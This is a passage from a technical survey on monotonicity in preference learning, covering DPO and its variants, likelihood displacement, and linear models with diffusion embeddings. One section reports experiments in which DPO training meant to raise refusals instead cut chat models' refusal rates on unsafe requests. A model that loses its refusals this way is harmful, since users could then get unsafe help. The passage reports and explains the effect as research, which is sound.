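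If $N$ is the inverse of the Hessian, then $v_a = N_{aa} - N_{ab}$, so the argument shows that each diagonal entry of $N$ is larger than the other entries in its row. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues derived this from known facts about such matrices and concluded that the table is individually monotone. Bareilles and colleagues used the argument about the largest value to prove full pairwise monotonicity as well.

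In a small example with the Gaussian root law, $\sigma^2=1$ and three items, annotators have compared $a$ with $b$ once and $b$ with $c$ once. Raising the margin of $a$ over $b$ by 1 raises the score of $a$ by 0.375 and lowers the scores of $b$ by 0.25 and $c$ by 0.125. The score of $c$ changes because $c$ was compared with $b$, but this change cannot make $c$ overtake $a$.

Adding a new comparison can affect the gap differently from strengthening an old one. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Benefits of Diversity* that a new comparison widens the gap only if its margin exceeds the margin the model already predicted. Under the uniform root law, the model predicts a margin of about 0.67 when $a$ leads by 3 points. If an annotator then reports a margin of 0.5 in favor of $a$, the gap narrows, which is reasonable because the report is less favorable than the prediction.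 Monotonicity theorems therefore concern either an increase in an existing margin or a new comparison with the largest possible margin. When annotators only pick a winner, every comparison has that margin.

Other per-item methods have similar guarantees. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia found that a large class of models fitted by maximum likelihood satisfies a strong monotonicity property. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) set aside generalization between responses and proved that, for every $\beta$, moving a response up in one annotator's ranking never lowers its probability under DPO.

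They also show that a table does not guarantee monotonicity. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to do at least as well as any other policy in head-to-head comparisons, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from the reference model. Per-item Nash learning is monotone on all datasets only if $\tau$ is at least 3/8, or 1/8 if every annotator ranks all the responses. The method's original experiments used $\tau = 0.008$. In one example with real rankings and $\tau = 0.01$, moving a response up in one annotator's ranking lowered its probability from 0.59 to 0.45.

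### A linear model that fails

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues show that individual monotonicity can fail with only two features. Let the score of an item be $\theta\cdot\varphi$, with features $\varphi(a) = (1,0)$ and $\varphi(b)=(2,0)$, and let both weights start at zero. An annotator reports that $a$ beats $b$. The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score gap is $-0.5$, and the gradient of the gap is $(1,0)-(2,0) = (-1,0)$. A gradient step of size $h$ therefore moves the weights to $(-h/2,\,0)$, which lowers the score of $a$ by $h/2$ and the score of $b$ by $h$. The gap grows from 0 to $h/2$, but the preferred item's score falls.

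A third item $c$ with features $(0,1)$ keeps its score of 0. It started with the same score as $a$ and now scores higher, although it was never part of a comparison. If training continues until the weights reach $(-3,0)$, the model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with 95% probability. But if the model also generates responses by applying a softmax to these scores, the probability of generating $a$ has fallen from 33% to 4.7%, and the probability of generating $c$ has risen to 95%.

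Nonlinearity is not the cause. The model is linear, its loss is convex, and it can make the gap as large as the data require. The cause is coupling. The change in the score of $a$ is proportional to

$$\varphi(a)\cdot\big(\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\big) = \lVert\varphi(a)\rVert^2 - \varphi(a)\cdot\varphi(b) = 1 - 2.$$

Training raises $a$'s score in proportion to the squared length of its features and lowers it in proportion to its coupling with $b$. Here the coupling is larger, so the score falls. This can happen even when the features are not parallel. With $\varphi(b) = (2,1)$, the weights could produce any pair of scores for the two items, yet the first step would still lower $a$'s score by $h/2$.

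For a linear model with only two items, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues give the exact condition for individual monotonicity:

$$\varphi(a)\cdot\varphi(b) \;\le\; \min\big(\lVert\varphi(a)\rVert^2,\ \lVert\varphi(b)\rVert^2\big).$$

Rescaling the features to equal length always satisfies this condition, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With more items, however, it does not guarantee that the preferred item's score rises, because the comparisons among them also affect where the minimum lies. In one of the paper's examples, five items have features of equal length, but strengthening a comparison by one unit lowers the preferred item's score by about 0.05.

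### What survives with shared parameters

In the linear example, the gap widened even though the preferred item's score fell. Bareilles and colleagues prove that the gap also widens for a wide class of models, including neural networks, near a suitable minimum.

Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the scores of the two responses, $g = \nabla s_a - \nabla s_b$ the gradient of the gap, and $H$ the Hessian of the whole loss at a local minimum. Add the comparison "$a$ beats $b$" with a small weight $\varepsilon$ and loss $\ell(s_a - s_b)$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the total gradient is zero:

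$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\ell'(s_a-s_b)\,g = 0.$$

If $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation has exactly one solution near the old minimum and that the solution moves smoothly with $\varepsilon$. Differentiating at $\varepsilon=0$ gives the rates of change of the parameters and of the gap:

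$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\ell'\,H^{-1}g, \qquad \frac{d(s_a-s_b)}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\ell'\; g^{\top}H^{-1}g.$$

The derivative $\ell'$ is negative for the Bradley–Terry loss, and $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ is positive unless $g$ is zero, so the gap widens. Coupling cannot reverse the sign because the same vector $g$ appears on both sides of $H^{-1}$. The result applies to DPO, where the probability of $a$ rises relative to that of $b$.

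Bareilles and colleagues argue that a tiny weight is realistic, since one comparison is a small part of a large dataset. The condition on $H$ is harder to meet. If a network can get every comparison right and scale up its scores, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, and without a regularizer it has no minimum. Networks with more parameters than examples also tend to have directions in which the loss is flat. The theorem also follows only one minimum as the data change, but a developer who retrains from a new seed may reach a different minimum with a smaller gap.

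The global version applies to convex losses with a strongly convex regularizer, and it does not require the new comparison's weight to be tiny. In the proof, that weight rises gradually from 0 to 1 and the gap never shrinks, so the gap cannot be smaller at the end. The linear model with features $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ has this global guarantee for the gap when its parameters have a Gaussian prior, but the preferred item's score still falls.

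For individual scores, the same calculation requires a table of couplings at the minimum. For any two responses $y$ and $w$ to the prompt, let

$$K_{yw} = \nabla s_y^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla s_w .$$

Favoring $a$ over $b$ changes the score of $a$ in proportion to $K_{aa}-K_{ab}$ and the score of $b$ in proportion to $K_{ab}-K_{bb}$. For every pair, the score of $a$ never falls and the score of $b$ never rises if no entry of $K$ is larger than the diagonal entry in its row, a property called max-diagonal dominance. In the per-item model, $K$ is the inverse matrix $N$, which has this property.

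A language model's $K$ has a row for every possible response, so the condition covers an enormous number of pairs. A single response can break the condition if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of $a$ but is longer, just as $(2,0)$ breaks it for $(1,0)$. Bareilles and colleagues conclude that individual monotonicity is highly unlikely to hold for language models. Simulations by Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues support this conclusion, since randomly chosen features rarely guaranteed monotonicity when items far outnumbered features.

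This argument is weaker than it looks, because max-diagonal dominance guarantees individual monotonicity on all pairs, while a particular comparison only needs $K_{ab}$ to be no larger than $K_{aa}$ and $K_{bb}$. Annotators compare a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so a violation somewhere in the matrix need not affect any comparison in the data. Whether it does has to be tested, and in experiments by Bareilles and colleagues on six Llama models, preferred responses' scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

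The conditions for a single gradient step are easier to check because they do not involve $H$. Write $g_a$, $g_b$ and $g_c$ for the gradients of the scores. For a small step on "$a$ beats $b$" alone, the conditions and their values in the linear example are:

| Effect of the step | Condition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The gap widens | $\lVert g_a-g_b\rVert^2 > 0$ | $1$ |
| The score of $a$ rises | $g_a\cdot(g_a-g_b) > 0$ | $-1$ |
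| The score of $b$ falls | $g_b\cdot(g_b-g_a) > 0$ | $2$ |
| $a$ gains on $c$ | $(g_a-g_c)\cdot(g_a-g_b) > 0$ | $-1$ |

The first condition fails only if the two gradients are identical. Since the gap widens, the preferred answer's score must rise or the other answer's score must fall. But in practice a training step averages over many comparisons, and the other comparisons may narrow the gap between $a$ and $b$.

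All these results also require a loss for which a report of "$a$ beats $b$" always pushes the gap upwards, however large it already is. The Bradley–Terry loss satisfies this, but two alternatives to DPO's loss do not. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a loss equivalent to $(1-t)^2$ for a gap of $t$, which pulls the gap towards 1. If the gap is already 2, another report in favor of $a$ makes it smaller, even in a table. This limit is meant to stop training from widening gaps forever, but it means that IPO is not pairwise monotone.

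The proof needs a smooth loss, so it does not apply to SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), whose loss $\max(0,\,1-t)$ has a kink at 1 and is flat beyond it. A small gradient step on a single comparison still never narrows the gap. The framework does not cover losses that depend on a response's own score or probability as well as the gap, including some proposed fixes to DPO.

### Whether a falling score matters

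Someone might object that the fall in the score of $a$ is meaningless, because a Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores. On this view, only pairwise monotonicity matters, and shared parameters preserve it.

The objection is right about the absolute level of the scores. If the scores of $a$, $b$ and every other response fell by the same amount, neither the reward model's predictions nor the policy trained on it would change.

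But the difference between the scores of $a$ and $c$ matters too, and it has changed. When the weights reach $(-3,0)$, the model predicts that $c$ would beat $a$ 95% of the time. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the RLHF policy generates $c$ 95% of the time and $a$ less than 5%. Users see the responses a model generates, not its scores, so the position of $a$ relative to all the alternatives is what matters to them. The objection is therefore a good reason to replace individual monotonicity with full pairwise monotonicity, which shared parameters also break.

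It can be reasonable for $c$ to gain on $a$ when an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. Suppose the first feature counts insults, and $a$ contains one, $b$ contains two and $c$ contains none. The annotator's choice is evidence that insults are bad, so a model that now favors $c$ has generalized sensibly. Suppose instead that the feature counts relevant facts, and the annotator chose $a$ because $b$ rambled. The model has then learned to penalize relevant facts. A single comparison is compatible with both explanations, and which one the model learns depends on the features. A strict monotonicity requirement would rule out the sensible inference along with the harmful one.

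A developer who wants to know whether $a$ is good, not just better than $b$, can also ask for a rating. In the model of Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, a rating is a comparison with a threshold learned along with the weights. Raising the rating of $a$ never lowers its score relative to the threshold, even when items share features, but $a$ may not gain on some other responses.

### The incentive to misreport

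If honest feedback can hurt the response an annotator prefers, annotators have a reason to withhold it or to lie. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues raise this concern, as do Bareilles and colleagues, and the linear example shows how it could arise. Suppose an annotator ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last, and the developer asks only about $a$ and $b$. With enough training, an honest answer leads to weights of $(-3,0)$ and a model that generates $c$, the annotator's last choice, 95% of the time. The annotator does better by falsely answering "$b$ beats $a$", which leads to weights of $(3,0)$ and a model that generates $b$ 95% of the time.

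To exploit this, annotators would have to know roughly how the model generalizes and care about what it generates. Paid annotators working through thousands of prompts probably do neither. Contributors to a platform such as Tournesol may well care, because their comparisons affect which videos it recommends. An organized group of them could learn by experiment how its reports change the results.

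Monotonicity would remove the reason to reverse a comparison to raise the score of $a$, but annotators could still gain by exaggerating. In the generalized Bradley–Terry model, a larger reported margin always raises the score of $a$, so an annotator who thinks $a$ is slightly better can raise its score further by claiming that it is far better. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that when margins are bounded, one comparison can change the scores by at most an amount proportional to the prior's variance $\sigma^2$. A tighter prior gives more protection against exaggeration but also makes the model learn more slowly from honest reports.

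Strategyproofness would rule out such gains. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it to mean that no labeler benefits from misreporting their own preferences, whatever data the other labelers provide. The paper also defines a weaker version that allows a limited incentive to misreport.

Some annotators may do better by not taking part, even when the learner is a table. Holliday and colleagues studied the effect of adding an annotator who submits a full ranking under per-item DPO. In one case, based on real rankings of four responses and the reference probabilities of a Mistral model, adding an annotator who ranked a response first lowered that response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. This does not contradict the monotonicity theorem, because the annotator's ranking also includes comparisons among the other three responses, and these can help a rival more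 than first place helps the favorite.

With $\beta=0.1$, such cases occurred in about 14–20% of the datasets where one annotator can make a difference, depending on the reference model. The effects were negligible when the reference model gave all four responses equal probability. When Holliday and colleagues trained language models with DPO on the same rankings, nearly all the predicted reversals appeared.

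## Why preferred answers become less likely during preference training

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can widen while both log-probabilities fall. Several groups noticed in 2024 that the preferred responses in the training data often became less likely as the DPO loss fell. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and developed the explanation that later papers build on. By their definition, displacement occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must become more likely. Displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

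It has two causes. The DPO loss permits displacement even in a table, and coupling between responses can bring it about.

### What the loss permits

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives $a$ a probability of 0.3, $b$ 0.4 and $c$ 0.3, and an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the following two policies have the same DPO loss, 0.22, down from 0.69 before training:

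| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

In both policies, $a$ is three times as likely as $b$, and the loss depends only on this ratio. Yet under the second policy, the preferred response has lost half its probability, and a response that appears in no comparison has 80%. A table can represent either policy, so the ambiguity does not come from shared parameters.

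*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how DPO is derived. The RLHF objective penalizes movement away from the reference model over all possible responses. The paper proves that an objective that applies this penalty only to the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss.

Let $t$ be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where it is negative. The total penalty over all responses cannot be negative, because the probabilities must sum to one, but the sum over just two responses can be, and it is lowest when both have fallen to about 37% of their reference probability. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward,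 which is likely when the dataset holds two responses per prompt, probability can move to that response without lowering the expected reward, and the penalty does not include that response. At the optimum of this second objective, every response in the data has therefore fallen to about 37% of its reference probability or less, whether annotators preferred it or not.

This result describes an optimum, and gradient descent on the DPO loss need not end up there. A table, for one, does not.

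### What coupling adds

In a table with a softmax, a gradient step on "$a$ beats $b$" raises the score of $a$ by some amount $u$, lowers the score of $b$ by $u$ and leaves the other scores alone. The new probability of $a$ is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a) + \pi(b)\,e^{-2u} + \big(1-\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big)\,e^{-u}}.$$

The denominator is less than one, so the preferred response gains probability at any step size. Starting from the reference model in the example, the table reaches the loss of 0.22 with $a$ at 55%, $b$ at 18% and $c$ at 27%. Only training on other comparisons can lower $a$'s probability, such as one that $a$ loses or, starting from these probabilities, one in which $c$ beats $b$.

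A language model computes the score of each possible next token as an inner product $w\cdot h$. Each token has its own vector $w$, while all tokens share the hidden embedding $h$, which is the network's summary of the text so far. In a toy version, $h$ is a single number that starts at 0, and the token vectors are fixed at $-1$ for "No", $-2$ for "Never" and $1$ for "Yes". Each word starts with a probability of 33%. The gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" is $-h - (-2h) = h$, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases $h$. This also raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the scores of the other two words, so when $h$ reaches 1, the probability of "No" has fallen to 11% and that of "Never" to 4%, while that of "Yes" has risen to 84%.

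In a real model the token vectors change too. For responses of one token, Razin and colleagues show that a small step changes $\log \pi(a)$ in proportion to

$$\big(1-\pi(a)+\pi(b)\big)\lVert h\rVert^2 + (w_a - \bar w)\cdot(w_a - w_b), \qquad \bar w = \sum_z \pi(z)\,w_z .$$

The first term comes from training the token vectors. It equals the table's rate of increase times the squared length of $h$, so it is never negative. The second term comes from changes in $h$ and can be negative, especially when $w_a$ and $w_b$ are similar. Among the remaining tokens, those whose vectors point most strongly along $w_a - w_b$ gain most.

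If $h$ stays fixed, the second term disappears and the preferred token cannot lose probability. This counts against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who suggested that lowering the rejected response's probability moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. Their analysis held $h$ fixed, and in that setting the simultaneous upward push on the preferred token always outweighs this effect.

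For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let $H_a$ and $H_b$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}(a,b) = H_a\cdot H_b - \lVert H_a\rVert^2 .$$

The CHES score is the quantity that made the preferred answer's score fall in the previous section's linear model, with summed hidden embeddings as the features. A high CHES score predicts displacement. The exact formula has a coefficient for each pair of positions. CHES simplifies it by setting them all to one, although up to about 30% were negative in the models tested. The theory also treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, so it ignores how the rest of the network couples them.

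The CHES score still predicted displacement well when separate models were trained on groups of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The groups covered five levels of CHES. Preferred responses fell more in probability in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

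### From "No" to "Yes", and from refusal to compliance

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on a single prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would agree with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

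| Model | Preference | Preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

Displacement does not require limited capacity or conflicting examples, because it occurred when an eight-billion-parameter model trained on a single comparison, which it has ample capacity to fit. Displacement also occurred without the earlier fine-tuning, but in that case probability moved to an opposite answer only in Gemma.

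The reversals could be brief. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps, but after 25 steps lower-case "no" had the largest gain, 0.90. How bad the displacement looks therefore depends partly on when training stops.

The second experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A refusal counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Gemma-2B's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

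The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never". The researchers used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, which may have enlarged the drop. The loss still went down as intended, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed a problem.

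Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that the scores of both preferred and rejected responses rose at some training steps and fell at others. The six were base models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and their instruct versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Scores moved in the expected directions more often in the base models than in the instruct models, but they call this pattern "far from robust". This difference would make sense if an instruct model's answers to a prompt are more alike, as two refusals are, though the experiment did not test that.

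### Changing the loss

The simplest fix is to add a loss term that raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning does. With weight $\lambda$, this term adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla\log\pi(a)\rVert^2$ to the rate at which $\log\pi(a)$ rises, so a large enough $\lambda$ outweighs the coupling with $b$. Adding the term prevented the drop in the refusal experiment.

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which DPO is derived by replacing $t\log t$ with another function $f(t)$. The loss then compares $f'(t)$ for the two responses instead of $\log t$. The slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the derivation fails. To avoid the built-in fall to 37%, $f$ must also have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. They prove that this second condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Their choice, $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, has its minimum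 at 1 and gives a loss called SquaredPO, which compares values of $\log t / t$.

A calculation using the experiments' setting of $\beta = 0.01$ suggests why this helps. To fit a 95% preference by lowering only the rejected response, DPO must reduce that response's log-probability by about 300, while SquaredPO must reduce it by only about 4. Coupling therefore has a much smaller change to pass on to the preferred response.

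The formula also has a drawback, because $\log t/t$ peaks at $t = e$. Once the preferred response is more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as under the reference model, SquaredPO lowers its probability. It also raises the probability of a rejected response that is already above that threshold. Pairwise monotonicity can therefore fail for SquaredPO, although it holds for DPO near a suitable minimum.

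The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's outputs with the original model's. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass through the data to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at about 51%. SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the original model, although the researchers had not tuned its settings. Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept doing so in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. All the experiments used LoRA, and most used only this model and dataset.

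Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's comparison but add a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses changes:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(a)+\bar\pi(b)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right)^2 .$$

In the three-response example, such a penalty favors the first policy, which leaves $c$ at 0.3. For real responses, $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the probability of a whole response is too sensitive to length and to small changes. The pair's true combined probability can change even when the sum of these averages stays constant, so the penalty no longer guarantees that unseen responses keep the same total probability.

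The paper also shows that displacement is uneven across tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst-affected token's log-probability in a response typically fell by about 10. A drop of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. The penalty, which acts most strongly on improbable tokens, removed much of these extreme drops, while the other tokens changed about as much as they did without it.

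The resulting method, N-DPO, did better than DPO on all three models tested. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. It also shows how much scores on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed, on average, from before training.

| Model | Win rate, DPO (%) | Win rate, N-DPO (%) | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
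| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.80 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.58 | +0.72 |

Adding the supervised term to DPO instead cut Llama's win rate to 4.1%, so raising the probability of preferred responses can be worse than letting it fall. The new penalty doesn't always help either. When added to SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, it lowered Llama's win rate from 26.7% to 25.5% and worsened OLMo's average benchmark change from −0.73 to −4.81. It also adds another setting to tune, and Im and colleagues note that it does not extend to methods that collect new responses during training.

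These repairs change how strongly training pushes on each response but do not remove the coupling. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) reports that many preference losses share the same local update directions and differ only in how strongly they push on each response.

### Changing the data or the update

Coupling is most harmful when the two responses are similar, so one remedy is to leave similar pairs out. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of comparisons with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Refusal rates then rose more than they did with the supervised term. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data. But the filter left roughly 18 comparisons, and refusals fell again when they kept more than 15% of the data. Training on a set of human-labeled pairs, each with one refusal and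 one compliant answer, caused no displacement even without filtering. Developers who can collect clearly different responses may therefore not need to discard any pairs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to learn from the similar pairs instead. They first run DPO on pairs whose two responses differ by more than 3 in log-probability under the reference model. They then train on the remaining pairs with their method, ComPO, which doesn't compute gradients. ComPO makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then updates the model towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed, or skips the update if too few passed.

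This addresses coupling directly, because the test measures how a change to shared parameters affects both responses. In repeated trials on one pair for each of two models, the preferred response never became less likely. However, the changes were tiny. In one trial, its log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728. The test also does not measure any other responses, so it cannot detect a harmful one becoming more likely at the same time.

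For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.6% with ordinary DPO, 32.9% after dropping the similar pairs and 35.8% after using them in ComPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on this test, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that its shorter answers may explain the drop. The experiments ran on 30 GPUs, although each needed less memory than with DPO.

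ComPO also has a convergence theorem, but its main assumption is hard to satisfy. It requires a single objective that ranks any two models exactly as the test does. Suppose models A, B and C give the preferred response log-probabilities of −10, −9 and −8, and the rejected response −10, −11 and −9. B beats A on the test, but C neither beats nor loses to A or B. The objective would therefore have to give C the same value as both A and B, while giving A and B different values. No such objective exists if training can move the two probabilities this freely.

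### When displacement does harm

A fall in the probability of one exact wording means little by itself. The response with a log-probability of −46.8 had a chance of about $5\times10^{-21}$ before training, so users would not have noticed if it had halved. The effect on users depends on whether other responses with the same meaning also become less likely, and on what replaces them. When Llama moved from "Yes" to "yes", the answer stayed the same. Displacement is concentrated in a few tokens, which also helps explain why DPO often improves a model's answers while making the preferred responses in its training data less likely. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

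A drop in the preferred answer's probability is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, almost anything that replaces a correct answer is wrong, and several groups have found that DPO can lower scores on mathematical and reasoning tests. Unsafe requests have many good refusals, but training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it less likely to refuse at all.

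It is also hard to predict from the data which responses will become more likely. Training the two chat models only on pairs in which both responses comply with an unsafe request lowered their refusal rates, although displacement, by making both responses less likely, might be expected to leave more room for refusals. A developer therefore has to sample responses from the trained model and check them, because neither the loss nor the probability of the preferred responses shows which responses have replaced them.

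## Models that generalize and stay monotone

A table is monotone, but it gives every item that nobody has compared the same score of zero. A linear model can score such items from their features, but a comparison that favors an item can lower that item's score. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues avoid both problems with a linear model that restricts how the items' features may overlap. As far as they know, it is the first model to combine generalization with a guarantee of monotonicity.

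### A linear model with a diffusion prior

Item $i$ again has the score $s_i = \theta\cdot\varphi(i)$, where the feature list $\varphi(i)$ is its embedding. The loss extends that of the generalized Bradley–Terry model:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\sum_{i<j}\kappa_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2 + \sum_{(a,b,m)}\Big[\Phi(s_a-s_b) - m\,(s_a-s_b)\Big].$$

The Gaussian prior now applies to the weights instead of the scores. The middle sum is new, and it pulls the scores of similar items together. The developer chooses each $\kappa_{ij}\ge 0$ to express how similar items $i$ and $j$ are before any feedback arrives, with larger values pulling their scores closer. If every item has a single feature of its own and all the $\kappa_{ij}$ are zero, the model is again a table with a separate score for each item.

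As before, let $v_i$ be the rate at which the score of item $i$ changes when an annotator raises the margin of $a$ over $b$. Let $G$ be the matrix of inner products $\varphi(i)\cdot\varphi(j)$. If $G$ has an inverse,

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,G^{-1} + W\Big)\,v = e_a - e_b .$$

The right side has a 1 for $a$, a $-1$ for $b$ and zeros elsewhere. $W$ is a graph Laplacian whose edges come from the comparisons and the $\kappa_{ij}$. When the model is a table, $G$ is the identity matrix and the equation becomes the heat equation used in the proof for tables.

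Other embeddings change how heat spreads. A negative entry of $G^{-1}$ between two items acts as an extra link between them, and the sum of an item's row sets how fast heat leaks out of that item. A positive entry between two items would be a link with negative strength, which has no counterpart in heat flow. The proof therefore requires an inverse whose off-diagonal entries are never positive and whose rows all have positive sums. Fageot and colleagues call such a matrix super-Laplacian. They call $\varphi$ a diffusion embedding if $G + \varepsilon I$ has a super-Laplacian inverse for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Adding $\varepsilon I$ handles the case where $G$ has no inverse, as when items outnumber features.

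By their theorem, a model with a diffusion embedding is individually monotone for every root law, every $\sigma$ and every $\kappa$. The comparisons add only ordinary heat links, so the table's argument still applies, and the model also has full pairwise monotonicity.

### Channels and overlapping tags

In the paper's main example, which comes from video recommendation, each video belongs to one channel, and its score is the channel's score plus a residual of its own. The embedding has a 1 for the video's channel, a 0 for every other channel, and a feature of size $q$ that no other video shares. For a channel with $n$ videos, the inverse matrix links each pair of videos with strength $1/\big(q^2(n+q^2)\big)$ and gives each video a leak of $1/(n+q^2)$. Both values are positive, so this is a diffusion embedding.

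Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$, $q=1$, the root law is Gaussian, and an annotator has compared video $a$ once with video $b$ from another channel. Raising $a$'s margin over $b$ by 1 raises $a$'s score by 0.4 and lowers $b$'s by 0.4. It also raises the score of a second video in $a$'s channel, which nobody has compared with anything, by 0.2, whereas a table would leave that video's score at zero.

This works because the channels don't overlap. Suppose instead that videos carry tags, each with its own weight. One video is tagged only "cooking", another "cooking" and "travel", and a third only "travel". Annotators have compared every pair once. If an annotator raises the margin of the cooking video over the mixed one by 1, the weight of "travel" falls by 0.375, which is reasonable. But the comparison between the two single-tag videos keeps their weights close together, so the weight of "cooking", which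 is also the cooking video's score, falls by 0.125.

Fageot and colleagues prove their theorem with a random walk, which explains the difference. The walk moves from item to item along the links and has some chance of ending at each step. If $G$ has a super-Laplacian inverse, $G_{ij}/G_{jj}$ is the chance that a walk starting at $i$ ever reaches $j$. One way to get from $i$ to $k$ is to go through $j$, so

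$$\frac{G_{ik}}{G_{kk}} \;\ge\; \frac{G_{ij}}{G_{jj}}\cdot\frac{G_{jk}}{G_{kk}} .$$

In a diffusion embedding, if the cooking video resembles the mixed one and the mixed one resembles the travel video, the cooking and travel videos must resemble each other. They share no tag, so their embedding is not a diffusion embedding. Adding private features of any size does not change that, although a large enough private feature can still restore individual monotonicity. Because chances are never negative, no two items in a diffusion embedding can have a negative inner product, so a developer cannot use features to mark two items as opposites.

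### Good embeddings

The diffusion condition is stricter than individual monotonicity requires. Fageot and colleagues call an embedding good if the matrix of couplings at the minimum has max-diagonal dominance no matter which items annotators have compared or how often. Every diffusion embedding is good, but some good embeddings are not diffusion embeddings. It is generally hard to check whether an embedding is good, because the property must hold for infinitely many possible sets of comparisons. When $G$ is invertible, a developer can confirm that an embedding is a diffusion embedding by inverting one matrix.

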